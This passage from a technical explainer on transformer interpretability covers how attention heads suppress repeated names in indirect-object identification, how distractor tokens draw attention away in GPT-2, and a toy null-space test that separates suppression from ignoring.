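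*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a similar pattern in three Pythia models. The head that did most to favour the correct name over the repeated one gave the repeated name between 34 and 93 percent of its attention, depending on the model. Copying developed before suppression during training. This order fits one of McDougall and colleagues' hypotheses, that suppressing heads form to correct indiscriminate copying, but does not prove it on its own.

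Telling a model to avoid a subject can also make a head attend to it more. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that when a prompt forbade a concept, average attention to words for that concept fell slightly, but attention from one middle-layer head rose by 0.068. Testing whether this head then suppresses the concept would require intervening on its output.

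#### Cancelling the wrong name

Very small models can suppress a name by cancelling it in the output. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained transformers on short sequences of symbols that stood for names. A model with one layer and one head could not predict the correct name, but a model with two heads always did.

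The first head's output was close to the sum of the two names' directions, and the second's was close to the correct name's direction minus the wrong one's. If the first head adds 1 to both logits and the second adds 1 to the correct name and −1 to the wrong one, the totals are 2 and 0. The final output then contains almost no trace of the wrong name, even though that name affects what both heads write. The second head also contributed a little to the sum, so the separation was not perfect.

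### Distractors that draw attention away

A token can also reduce a head's output by taking attention from another token, without pushing any logit down. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for this in GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders to split each head's output into features, then expressed each feature as rules about pairs of tokens. An absence rule applies when a distractor that does not activate the feature receives more attention than the token that normally does.

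One feature in the first layer responds to the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to an earlier "://". If the address contains "twitter", "com" attends to that word instead. The table shows how strongly each of these two tokens attracts attention from "com" and how much each contributes to the feature when it receives that attention.

| Earlier token | Attention score | Contribution to the feature |
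|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

As in the example with the boxes, "twitter" affects the output through the keys, even though it has almost no effect on this feature through the value projection.

Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor for more than a quarter of first-layer features and for a larger share in later layers. These counts are weak evidence, because the search covered thousands of input features, so it would find some matches by chance, and it accepted any negative contribution, however small. The researchers got better evidence for first-layer features by inserting one to four copies of a distractor into real texts. Each added copy weakened the output feature further. Between 5 and 25 percent of natural-text examples that matched a rule also contained its distractor.

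### A test that separates the two

Changing an unread feature at the head's input doesn't affect the head. If the head suppresses a token because of the feature, removing the feature or the signal that carries it should restore attention or output.

A toy head shows what a null-space analysis says in each case. Let the first coordinate of each name's vector be 1 for the first name in the sentence and −1 for the second, with 0 in the other coordinate. At the final token, let the second coordinate be 1 if the first name, John, is the repeated one. The suppressing head has

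W_Q = (0, −2), W_K = (1, 0)

This gives John a score of −2 and Mary a score of 2. The table compares this head with one whose key projection is (0, 1), which cannot read the order of the names, and with one whose query projection is (0, 2).

| Head | Null occupancy of name order in the key projection | Attention to John | Attention to John, signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | 0 | 2% | 50% |
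| Order unread | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Query sign reversed | 0 | 98% | 50% |

The suppressing head uses name order to avoid John. Name order lies entirely in the head's read subspace, so a null-space analysis correctly classifies the feature as used, even though the head's behaviour looks like ignoring. The head that cannot read name order does not avoid John.

The first and last heads have the same null spaces and singular values, but one avoids John and the other attends almost only to John. Null occupancy and the erasure score depend on squared quantities, so neither distinguishes suppression from its opposite. For attention, the signed connection f_iᵀ B f_j does distinguish them. For output, the sign of an attended word's effect on its own logit does the same, and Wang and colleagues used it to separate name movers from heads that lower the logits of the same names.

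Restoring attention to an avoided name is not quite enough to establish suppression, because damaging any signal that a head uses to choose between two names will even out its attention and increase the avoided name's share. Reversing the signal is a stronger test, because general damage would not make the head prefer the name it had avoided. Wang and colleagues' inverted signals and Merullo and colleagues' change of sign both reversed the preference.

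If attention does not return, the result is also ambiguous, because other heads may supply the same signal. The model's final output is an even less reliable measure. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads began to copy the correct name and the suppressing heads lowered the difference less.

If changing a feature has no effect on the head, the feature's null occupancy can help explain why. Occupancy well above chance suggests that the projection barely reads the feature. Occupancy near or below chance suggests that the projection reads it, but that something else cancels the effect or keeps it from mattering on the tested texts.
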